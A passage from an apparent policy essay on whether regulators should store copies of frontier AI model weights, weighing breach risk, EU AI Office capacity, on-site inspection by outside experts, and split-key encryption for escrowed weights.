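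An agency that collected weights from several developers would also make it possible for one breach to expose them all. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given period. The chance that all five have their weights stolen is 1 in 100,000. If an agency holds copies of all five models and has a 5% chance of a breach that exposes everything, that chance rises to about 5%. This is about 5,000 times higher, even though the agency is half as likely to be breached as any one developer.

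Some parts of government are probably better at keeping secrets than AI companies. The US Department of Energy protects nuclear weapons designs and has supercomputers that could run large models, so it would be a more sensible custodian than most agencies. But even perfect security at the department would not make the developer's own copy of the weights any safer, so a second copy can only add to the risk. The second copy would also give the government a powerful model that officials might want to use for purposes other than testing.

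The AI Office has 40 staff working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's chairs had called for a safety unit of 100, with higher pay for technical specialists. The Commission can also appoint experts from its scientific panel, most of whose members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Panel members have signed confidentiality declarations, but these don't protect weights stored on a university laptop. If the experts inspected the weights at the developer's premises, neither they nor the Commission would have to store a copy.

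On-site inspection is also practical because the developer already has the chips and software to run the model. But the inspectors depend on a company they may suspect of misleading them. The company could supply the wrong version, slow the work down or remove a model before they arrive. The EU's rules deal with some of this by letting the Commission set deadlines and minimum performance for the access it requests. An enclave or a fingerprint of the model's file could help show that the inspectors have the right version.

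A regulator that wanted to examine a deactivated model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, would have more reason than usual to take a copy. It could instead order the developer to preserve the model, much as courts order companies to keep evidence.

If the regulator didn't trust the developer to obey, it could hold an encrypted copy of the weights that it couldn't decrypt alone. The developer, the regulator and a court would each keep one part of the key, and any two parts would decrypt the file. The developer then couldn't destroy the evidence or block access to it, and a thief who broke into the regulator couldn't run the model without a second part of the key. Two key holders could still decrypt the file on an isolated machine and let the inspectors take away only their results.
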